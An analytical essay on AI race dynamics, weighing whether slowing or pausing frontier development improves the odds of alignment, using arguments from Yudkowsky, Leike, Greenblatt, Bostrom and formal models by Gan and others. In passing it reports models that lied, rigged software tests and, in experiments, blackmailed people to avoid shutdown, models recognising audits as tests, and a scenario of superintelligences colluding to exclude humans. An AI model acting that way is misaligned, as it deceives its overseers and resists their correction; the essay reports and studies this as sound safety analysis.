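In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky explains why he doesn't trust tests of alignment methods on weaker models. Researchers can test a method only on models too weak to kill everyone if the test goes badly, but the method then has to work on models that are strong enough to do so. He compares this with lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. They may well return the ten and steal the billion without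 having changed, because only the billion is worth stealing.

More testing of the same kind wouldn't close this gap. A hundred ten-dollar loans would show reliably how somebody handles ten dollars, but not how they would handle a much larger sum. If alignment tests have the same limit, an extra year or two of them would make developers more confident without making anyone much safer.

Yudkowsky's engineering example is Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe that lost contact with Earth three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes and knew the physics, but it couldn't reproduce eleven weightless months on Earth. Yudkowsky expects the difference between today's models and superintelligence to be much bigger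 than the difference between conditions on Earth and in flight. He also thinks AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood space, and likens them to alchemists, who had many recipes that worked.

He accepts that NASA's earlier experience helped and that most of its probes succeed. So the example shows that careful tests can miss a fatal fault, but not how often AI developers' tests would.

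### Only one try

NASA could lose a probe, correct its method and try again, but nobody will be around to do that if a superintelligence takes control. A commenter under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* distinguishes between failures that people can learn from and the point at which "failure kills the observer".

Yudkowsky says he does not mean that AI would take over in an instant, or that weaker models can teach researchers nothing, though critics often read him that way. He points to the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along most of its borders in 1929. French generals had already fought one war against Germany, and they could learn more from each battle of the next. They expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, leaving time to bring up troops. The Germans crossed too quickly for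 that, and France fell before it could use what it had learned.

This example partly supports slowing down. France might have survived a slower invasion, and developers might cope with a failure if they had more time to respond before a stronger model arrived. The case that slowing is not enough therefore depends more on the gap between safe tests and dangerous systems than on the lack of a second try.

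A developer who plans to correct a superintelligence after switching it on might not be able to, because the fault could be in whatever makes the model accept corrections. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Viking 1, a Mars lander that engineers could reprogram by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. No further update could reach the lander, and the engineers never regained contact.

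### Why a slower race still ends badly

Careful engineering makes a sound design more likely to work, but it can't supply the design. Yudkowsky imagines asking aerospace engineers for a contagious virus that safely makes people immortal. They would refuse because science has no good theory of what such a virus would look like, and an extra year would hardly change their minds. He thinks people understand ageing much better than what goes on inside a language model.

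Mowshowitz similarly criticizes what he calls Amodei's "operational excellence" theory of alignment, which holds that it will be enough for developers to do their jobs well and add moderate caution. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he believes even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence. If he is right, a slower race mostly gives other companies time to reach a standard that won't protect anyone.

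In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) repeats a comparison he first made in reply to Amodei's September essay. He likens AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see their own hand, with no idea where the edge is. Amodei proposes slowing to about 50 km/h, but Häggström argues that the driver needs to stop. In December he changed the 50 to 85, because Anthropic had promised to wait only 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors.

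The comparison works because Häggström assumes developers can see almost nothing ahead. A car at 50 km/h needs roughly 25 metres to stop, so a driver who can see one metre ahead will go over the edge anyway. With 40 metres of visibility, the same driver could stop in time at 50 km/h but not at 90. Whether slowing down is enough therefore depends on how early developers would recognise a dangerous level of capability, and on whether they would then stop.

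Researchers who spend a halt studying weak models may still not learn what they need if lessons from those models don't carry over to superintelligence. One answer is that a real theory carries over better than a collection of recipes, much as physics got the Mars Observer probe most of the way to Mars. But by Belrose's account, researchers had little except theory in the years before GPT-3 and achieved little with it, so it's doubtful that they'd find such a theory soon. A halt would at least remove the deadline, but it might have to last a very long time.

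### If rivals carry on

These authors agree with the opponents of racing that rivalry makes stopping harder. Mowshowitz endorsed the full text of the employees' July letter, including its warning about competitive pressure. But they disagree with Amodei about what a company should do if its rivals won't stop. Häggström complains that Amodei wants a longer waiting period but won't adopt it without guarantees that competitors will do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or prevent it.

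The blogger Scott Alexander calls this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and opposes it. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. On this view, many of the futures in which humanity survives have no pause, and in those it helps if AI companies take alignment seriously. Telling everyone who takes it seriously to quit would make those futures less likely. Mowshowitz rejects this argument, replying that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to carry on.

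Much of this disagreement depends on how hard alignment is. Alexander's argument holds only if careful developers noticeably improve the odds even during a race. Someone who thinks present methods will almost certainly fail gives up very little by telling those developers to leave.

### What present models have taught

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is much more hopeful about present methods. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls being nervous in early 2025. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and some of the resulting models lied, rigged software tests or, in experiments, blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo about it, which he says didn't age well.

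Anthropic tracks such behaviour with automated audits. One AI system tries to get a model to misbehave by putting it in a difficult scenario, such as facing imminent shutdown unless it harms people, and another judges what the model does. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the two Claude models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. Simple fixes reduced "agentic misalignment", the category that includes blackmail, to essentially zero. Anthropic added some examples of good behaviour, some training prompts and some synthetic data for its reward model.

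Leike calls the audits very imperfect, and models sometimes recognise them as tests. But when Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, the model became less aware of them and less misaligned. Leike concludes that test awareness accounts for little of the improvement.

This is good evidence that misalignment doesn't have to get worse as models get stronger, but weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought to test for. Leike was writing in January, and by September Amodei was acknowledging incidents at Anthropic that were similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe. Near-zero scores on a familiar kind of misbehaviour evidently didn't rule out such incidents.

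Progress of this kind has changed some researchers' minds. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He rejects the claim that developers get only one try, and thinks they can fail many times and learn from it. He doesn't expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models are so expensive and progress has been so smooth.

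Yudkowsky would reply that smooth progress still leads to models too dangerous to test. He argues that several superintelligences keeping one another in check wouldn't give people another try either, because nobody would survive to fix the arrangement if it failed. He expects the superintelligences to gain more by making a deal among themselves that leaves humans out.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay points out that the two sides disagree about how much of what researchers learn from weaker models still applies to the dangerous ones. Analogies with probes and forts can't settle that. The commenter adds that if a type of misalignment appears early, researchers can study it, although their fixes may not work on stronger models. If it appears late, they can first get a lot of safety work out of models that don't have it.

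Leike is hopeful for a similar reason. He concedes that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce, and that nobody has solved alignment for superhuman models. But he thinks developers only need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to take over the work.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks optimists extrapolate too far from current models. If AI takes over AI research, many years of progress could happen in one, and the resulting models might work so differently that today's evidence would be of little use in understanding them. Once models are far beyond human ability, he told Transformer, "lots of stuff starts breaking down". People can share this worry and still think well of current models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began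 as an internal Anthropic document, describes most of them as "pretty well aligned".

Greenblatt's view still allows that slowing down could help. Transformer reports that he thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, because the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Someone can therefore expect today's methods to fail on superintelligence and still consistently want a slower race, as long as researchers use the time to develop better methods. Someone who dismisses slowing down altogether must also believe that researchers couldn't find those methods in any amount of time it might realistically provide.

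### Getting a halt

A halt would need agreement from governments that have so far resisted even a slowdown. According to Alberto, Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

Governments would also struggle to check that everyone had stopped. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where countries couldn't detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions. The article makes this argument against Amodei's speed limit, but it would also apply to a halt in training for as long as data centres kept serving customers. Governments would have to let inspectors inside or switch the machines off, and either would be much harder to negotiate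 than a few months' delay.

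## When extra time changes the outcome

Racing matters most if alignment needs more work than developers will do in a hurry, but no more than they could do with a few extra years. So the value of an extra year depends on how much work remains, which nobody knows.

### How hard alignment might be

In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic described three scenarios without claiming to know which was true. In the optimistic one, methods that already existed, such as training on human feedback, are largely enough to align very capable systems. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a plausible outcome, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people can't control a system much more capable than themselves, so they shouldn't build it.

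A few months later, the researcher Sammy Martin divided the same range into ten levels, according to which methods would be enough. At level 1, models behave well by default, and at level 2, developers have to give careful human feedback in many kinds of situations. At higher levels, they need AI systems that help people supervise other AI systems, and tools for examining what happens inside a model. At level 10, aligning a superintelligence is impossible in practice.

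The effect of pace depends on how much calendar time alignment needs compared with the time available. A ranking of methods doesn't directly show how long each would take. A difficult method might need two years of experiments that have to be run in sequence, or it might need a great deal of work that thousands of AI researchers could do in parallel in a few months.

The time available for safety work could vary widely. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies by how much political will they require. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for alignment work, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company has limited computing power and very little support. Even a nine-month lead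 would give a company less than a tenth of the time that Plan A allows.

### What one more year is worth

An example with assumed numbers shows how the need for time and the supply of it interact. Suppose that developers avoid disaster only if they finish the necessary alignment research before dangerous systems arrive. The research takes an unknown number of years, which follows a lognormal distribution with a median of m and a spread of 1. This means that the work is as likely to take more than m years as less, and that there is about a two-in-three chance of it taking between m/2.7 and 2.7m years. If t years are available, the chance of finishing in time is

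P(success) = Φ(ln(t/m)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the results for an easy, a middling and a very hard version of the problem.

| Median research needed (assumed) | 1 year available | 2 years | 3 years | 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (m = 0.25) | 92% | 98% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 3 years (m = 3) | 14% | 34% | 50% | 92% |
| 50 years (m = 50) | under 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.2% | 8% |
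| Equal weight on each | 35% | 44% | 50% | 66% |

Increasing the time available from two years to three raises the chance of solving alignment by about 1 percentage point if the problem is easy, 16 if it is moderately hard and 0.2 if it is very hard. In the easy case, developers would almost certainly have finished within two years, and in the very hard case, they would still be far from finishing after three.

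Someone who gives the three cases equal weight should expect the extra year to add about 6 points. Averaging the difficulties first would understate the gain, because the three medians average almost 18 years and an extra year spent on an 18-year problem adds only about 2 points. When we don't know which case is true, the extra year has some value because it might be the one that changes the outcome. Even someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the problem is of middling difficulty, and splits the rest evenly between the other two cases, should expect a gain of about 2 points. That may or may not justify a year's delay, but 2 points aren't obviously negligible when the risk is a permanent loss of control.

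The middling case also covers a wide range of difficulty. An extra year adds about 11 percentage points to the chance of solving alignment if the median time needed is one year, and 6 if it is ten, so people can disagree about the difficulty by a factor of ten and still agree that a year would help.

Losing a year lowers the chance of success more than gaining a year raises it. If racing cuts the time available from two years to one, the chance of success falls by 21 percentage points in the middling case and by 6 in the easy one. So even someone fairly optimistic about alignment has some reason to worry about a race, if it is severe enough to take away time needed to solve the easy version of the problem.

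In the very hard case, only a very long delay makes a noticeable difference. Ten extra years, as in Greenblatt's Plan A, raise the chance of solving alignment from 0.06% to 8%. This is roughly why people who think present methods can't solve alignment call for an indefinite halt and take little interest in a slower race.

The example favors delay by assuming that researchers are as productive in the extra year as in the others and that waiting does no harm.

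### The danger of waiting

A lab that delays its next model usually keeps using its current one, which may itself be dangerous. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, weighs that danger against the benefit of more safety research. The main figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, wrote the week after the employees' July letter.

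The AI Futures Project describes a scenario that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The project presents these figures as what assessors might conclude, "for the sake of example", and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

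Gan imagines a lab that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, half goes to capability research and 5% to safety. The total doubles every six months, and better models speed up the research that produces their successors. At any moment the hazard, meaning the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, is

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

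Each increase of about 0.69 in S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the danger from the current model and every later one. State hazard builds up over time, while step hazard builds up with each gain in capability. A slower lab therefore faces more state hazard, but it has more time to increase S before it reaches the next level of capability.

For a short pause, after which the lab carries on exactly as it would have done, the trade comes down to a subtraction:

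benefit of a month = (share of later hazard that a month's research removes × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still.

At the start of Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual 5% of computing power cuts all later hazard by 8.3%. Almost all the danger is still ahead, and the first model is fairly safe to keep running, so a one-month pause lowers the total risk from 75% to about 72%. From month 15.9, near the end of the scenario, the same kind of pause raises the risk, because the model the lab keeps running has become dangerous and there is less future danger for the research to reduce.

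Delay helps only if the lab learns enough to make up for the longer exposure to danger. In a companion paper on competing labs, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan considers a case in which every model is equally dangerous to run and new models add no danger of their own. Safety knowledge grows at the same rate whatever the lab's pace, so a slow lab and a fast lab face the same hazard in month ten. The slow lab has more months to get through, so delay only makes things worse. Delay is valuable when later models are much more dangerous than earlier ones, because the lab can learn more before reaching them. Most people who worry about misalignment expect danger to rise this way, and Gan builds it into the main scenario, where three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months.

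This result also depends on when the danger ends. Gan counts it only until the end of the takeoff, assuming that a system still under control by then can help align its successors. If the danger continues afterwards, knowledge gained late in the takeoff stays useful, which makes late delays look better.

### When speed lowers the total

Slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. Gan models a case in which regulators cut capability research to 7.7% of the lab's computing power, which stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30. With no learning, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab takes all the same steps and spends longer with each dangerous model.

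Gan credits this accounting to the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026), who separate risk that accumulates with time from risk that accumulates with progress. If most of the risk accumulates with time, getting through the dangerous period faster lowers total risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarizes Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the argument. In that version, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could then improve the odds of long-run survival even though it raises near-term risk.

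The argument holds only if the extra wealth goes into protection. That is plausible for a society that cares more about staying alive as it gets richer, but less plausible for companies in a close race, which have a reason to spend their extra money on staying ahead. The argument also concerns growth over many years, whereas Gan's takeoff lasts 18 months. A society can hardly become rich enough in that time to change its attitude to safety, unless AI itself makes it rich very quickly.

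A pause can even lower risk by making a lab move faster afterward. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing from it. Computing power quadruples while the lab waits, so the lab later spends less time at each dangerous level. The result holds only if doubling the speed of a step at most doubles its danger per month. Citing Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Gan notes that if very fast steps are disproportionately dangerous, the same catch-up could raise the risk. This is the concern of people who worry that a pause would leave a stock of unused chips and lead to a sudden jump.

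### A 57-fold cut

The AI Futures Project prefers a policy that caps the risk each company may run per month, for example at 1%. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to enforce such a cap and to delay no level of capability by more than a year, so that China doesn't catch up. That depends on how quickly safety research can reduce the risk.

Gan uses a cap on state hazard of roughly 1.6% per company per month for three companies. With no safety knowledge, the model at the end of the takeoff would have a state hazard about 57 times that cap, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. If the lab put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction would take 17.2 months. This would give safety research 20 times its usual share of the computing power but make it only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes that returns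 diminish and that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated computing power.

The lab has 30 months to do this, 18 for the takeoff at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. At the productivity Gan's scenario assumes, the safety research takes 17.2 months, or 57% of that time. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as that, it would take more than 30 months even if the lab did nothing else, so no schedule would let the regulator keep both promises.

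That minimum is too lenient, since a lab that does nothing but safety research never builds the final model. Gan therefore tries a schedule in which the lab spends the first year entirely on safety and then repeats the development it would have done at full speed. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it and the rest can go to safety. The lab keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed, with an 8% chance of catastrophe at exactly 0.69. Gan doesn't know whether any schedule works when safety research is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive as assumed.

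The schedule also leaves no computing power for customers for 30 months, yet Gan assumes that the lab's computing power keeps doubling every six months. It's hard to see who would pay for that growth. A less demanding version spends seven and a half months on safety work alone and then gives customers about 39% of computing power, but it works only if safety research is at least as productive as the scenario assumes.

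If safety research is less productive than assumed, the delay soon exceeds any lead the United States is likely to have. A lab that slowed down just enough to stay under the cap would fall up to 25 months behind schedule if the research were half as productive, and up to 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. A regulator would then have to choose between keeping the cap and letting China catch up, or keeping the deadline and accepting more danger.

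### Where the numbers come from

Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan chose the model's figure of 8.3% so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, matching the AI Futures Project's example. The model therefore can't be evidence that a year of delay nearly halves the risk, because it assumes that result. It can show what else would have to be true if the forecasters' guesses were right.

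The AI Futures Project's example only loosely matches a pause, because the drop to 40% comes from the risk cap. The group proposes starting with a temporary pause, but only as a stopgap until other rules are ready. It cares most about slowing down late in the takeoff, when the risk of going too fast is highest and capable AI systems can help with alignment. If the drop to 40% depends on that help, an early pause of the same length might achieve much less, and the value of an early month would be lower than 8.3%.

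The starting risk is equally uncertain. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers gave medians of 5% to 10%. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk, the minimum productivity stays the same only because he lowers the cap in proportion. If the cap stayed the same and the full-speed risk were 25%, the same arithmetic would require a roughly 12-fold cut, which would take less than 11 months of full effort. So the 57-fold figure depends partly on how strict a cap Gan chose.

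The equations are more useful than the figures because they show what would have to be measured to know whether a delay is worthwhile: how quickly safety research reduces danger, and how much of what researchers learn still applies to stronger models. Gan's main scenario assumes that all of it does. If half is lost by the final model, the schedule of learning first requires more productive research than the scenario assumes. The Yudkowsky view is close to the claim that nearly all of it is lost, in which case a long pause on weak models achieves almost nothing, however hard people work during it.

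### Early or late

The same uncertainty affects when to slow down. Gan finds that it is best to pause at the start for safety research if that research is equally productive at every stage and its lessons carry over fully. In that case, a 12-month pause, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff and half of the early lessons are lost, the best time to begin the pause is month 9.2. Waiting until then instead of pausing at once lowers the risk by only about 3 percentage points, from 30% to 27%.

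These figures suggest that pausing a little too early is a much smaller mistake than not pausing. When most of the danger falls within three months, a regulator who waits for the perfect moment could easily miss it by misjudging the speed of the takeoff. But in Gan's model no lab or government tires of a pause, and in practice they might. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

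Bostrom prefers a late pause, partly because he thinks researchers can make faster progress on safety once AGI exists. Before then, they can study only its predecessors, so he expects moderate progress. Afterward, they can examine the system itself and use it to help with safety work. He expects this to bring a burst of progress lasting weeks to months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then diminishing returns. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

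Bostrom's case for going quickly is based on what would give people alive today the longest and best lives, not on what would maximize the chance of solving alignment. He assumes that an aligned superintelligence could cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, so people who die of old age during a delay lose centuries of life. In the simplest version of his model, which ignores timing, launching at once is better than never launching if the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97%.

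When he allows for safety progress, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(d₀ + r)/(d₀ − d₁)],

where p is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens now, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and d₀ and d₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which he sets at 2.5% and 0.07%. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Starting from a 50% risk, the formula gives no delay at all if safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, about nine years if it removes 10%, about four if it removes 50% and less than two if it removes 90%. Slow progress makes waiting futile and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary, so the longest delays come in between, much as in the example with three difficulty regimes.

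In Bostrom's formula, the risk from AI can only fall before launch. The reason to launch early is that people are dying of other causes, so his conclusion doesn't support the idea that haste makes alignment more likely to succeed. Someone could accept all his arithmetic and still hold that racing lowers the odds, provided they also thought lower odds were sometimes worth accepting. Bostrom leaves out the interests of future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction but little from waiting a few years.

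Other threats to humanity can also be a reason not to wait, even for someone who cares only about survival. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argued that delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time for alignment but prolongs exposure to dangers such as engineered pathogens, which an aligned superintelligence could help prevent. According to McAleese, delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is a large part of it and raise the total if AI is a small part. If the risk from AI is anywhere near the AI Futures Project's 75%, another year or two of exposure to other threats would hardly affect the total.

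A developer could use up its lead to take the late pause that Bostrom recommends, but he notes that any lead is currently only a few months. A few months might cover the first burst of safety progress after AGI arrives, but not the year of fairly fast progress he expects to follow.

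## How rivals trade speed against safety in models and experiments

Whether a developer uses its lead to work on safety depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theorists model this by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would benefit from changing only its own choice. They have to assume how dangerous AI is, but their models can show which features of a race put cautious developers at a disadvantage, although some of these results conflict.

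### One prize and one choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published as a journal article in 2016, presents an early model of this trade-off. Each of n teams starts with a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

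A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The size of μ determines how much skimping on safety helps a team win. At μ = 2, the capability gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice the advantage a team gains by dropping all its precautions. When μ is close to zero, capability hardly matters and every team drops all its precautions.

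The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. In equilibrium the gain se/μ equals the cost 1/n, so s = μ/(en) and

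P(disaster) = 1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least en. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win and so worries less about the safety of its own AI. More enmity does so because losing hurts more.

Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks when it is weak than when it is strong. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its caution depends on its lead. Suppose it leads by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. It can choose a safety level of 0.4 and still win, because the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to catch up. That would give the second team an expected payoff of 0.2, no more than it expects from losing (a 0.4 chance that the rival's AI works, times a payoff of 0.5 if it does). With a lead of only 0.1, the strongest team would have to cut its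 safety to 0.2 to be sure of winning.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Extra teams make the race more dangerous, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, more teams can make the race slightly safer. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks with safety and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

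These results depend on a race with a single finish line, where each competitor makes one decision about safety and cannot respond to its rivals. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter supports this picture, arguing that superintelligence is a race to a destination rather than an arms race, where each side tries to stay ahead of the other. Another commenter objects that AI will probably arrive in stages and that technology companies already compete to stay ahead. If so, the companies choose their level of safety many times and can react to each other.

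### Racing at a loss

A firm may keep racing even if it expects winning to do it more harm than good. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of doom if AGI arrives. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed and the risk of doom rises.

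In a model by three economists, once the number of firms passes a critical level, reaching AGI has negative expected value, but the firms still race for it. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win (quoted by UChicago Harris, 2026, the policy school where two of the economists work).

A firm that would prefer nobody built AGI may still do better by joining the race if it can't stop a rival from building it. Suppose AGI brings a 60% chance of a disaster that costs every firm 100, and otherwise a prize of 100 for the winner. A firm that stays out while a rival goes ahead expects to lose 60. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects to lose 60 from disaster and gain 20 from the prize, for a net loss of 40. Joining remains the better choice unless the firm's entry raises the chance of disaster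 above about 73%.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk also depends on the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because they can invest in safety as well as capabilities. Above the critical number, extra resources raise the risk. A plausible reason is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI wants to survive to benefit from it, while a firm racing at a loss mostly wants to beat the others. A regulator who rations chips could therefore make a crowded industry safer and a concentrated one more dangerous. The critical number depends on the size of the prize and the danger, so a regulator can't tell from theory alone whether an industry is above it.

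*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or later. Waiting is normally valuable because the firm can learn more before committing. The paper identifies a "suicide region" in which competition destroys that value and firms deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss. Making firms liable for harm can deter unsafe deployment, and sharing the prize weakens the incentive to be first. Verifying what rivals are researching slows the race during development but makes it less stable near the end, when one of them might try to break away.

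### Three labs and one disaster

Gan roughly estimates the size of the incentive to race by placing three labs in the takeoff scenario from the AI Futures Project. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research. Safety always gets 5% and customers get the rest, so a lab that speeds up takes computing power from its customers, not from safety. As in Gan's single-lab model, a faster lab still reaches dangerous levels of capability with less safety knowledge.

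A catastrophe at any of the three labs ruins them all. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a business of fixed value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as that business. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

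A lab accepts another month of delay if the month removes enough of the danger ahead. Let V be the reduction in cumulative hazard from one extra month. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the labs together want the month if

V ≥ r,

where r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving everything a month later. A lab deciding for itself wants it only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

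where N is the number of labs, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is Nr instead of r because a lab counts only its own third of the hazard that its speed creates for the three of them, yet bears the whole cost of waiting. The rest comes from the contest for the prize. In Gan's main case r is 0.25% a month and the racing lab's threshold is 8.3%, of which the contest accounts for 7.5 points. Racing labs therefore turn down delays that would be worth far more to them jointly than they cost.

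| Three labs unless stated | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

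Most of these numbers rest on assumptions. Besides using the AI Futures Project's 18 months and 75%, Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, that the prize makes up half of what is at stake, and that the discount rate is 3% a year. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that three labs would choose to put 50% of their computing power into capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if labs race this hard, not that they do. The required strength, at which a one-year lead raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 55%, isn't extreme.

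The common rule nearly halts capability research, at least at first. Computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months the labs have nearly 2,900 times as much as they started with, and even 0.06% of that is more than their original total. Investors probably wouldn't pay for such growth while models improved so slowly. The version with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine, and it leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

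Gan also divides the difference in risk between racing and the common rule into the part due to the contest and the part due to labs ignoring harm to one another. The split depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each lab instead counts all the hazard it creates but still competes for the prize, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm gives three times as much weight to every private benefit of speed. Averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

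That average falls to 44% if the full-speed danger is 25%. Below about 12%, the calibration fails because impatience and indifference to rivals' losses would push labs past the assumed research share even without a contest. Someone who thinks a takeoff is fairly safe should therefore blame the prize less.

#### What one cautious lab achieves

If one lab alone adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if all three labs followed it. If one lab makes a milder cut, to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three made the same cut. In this model, one lab's restraint therefore lowers the risk, but most of it remains.

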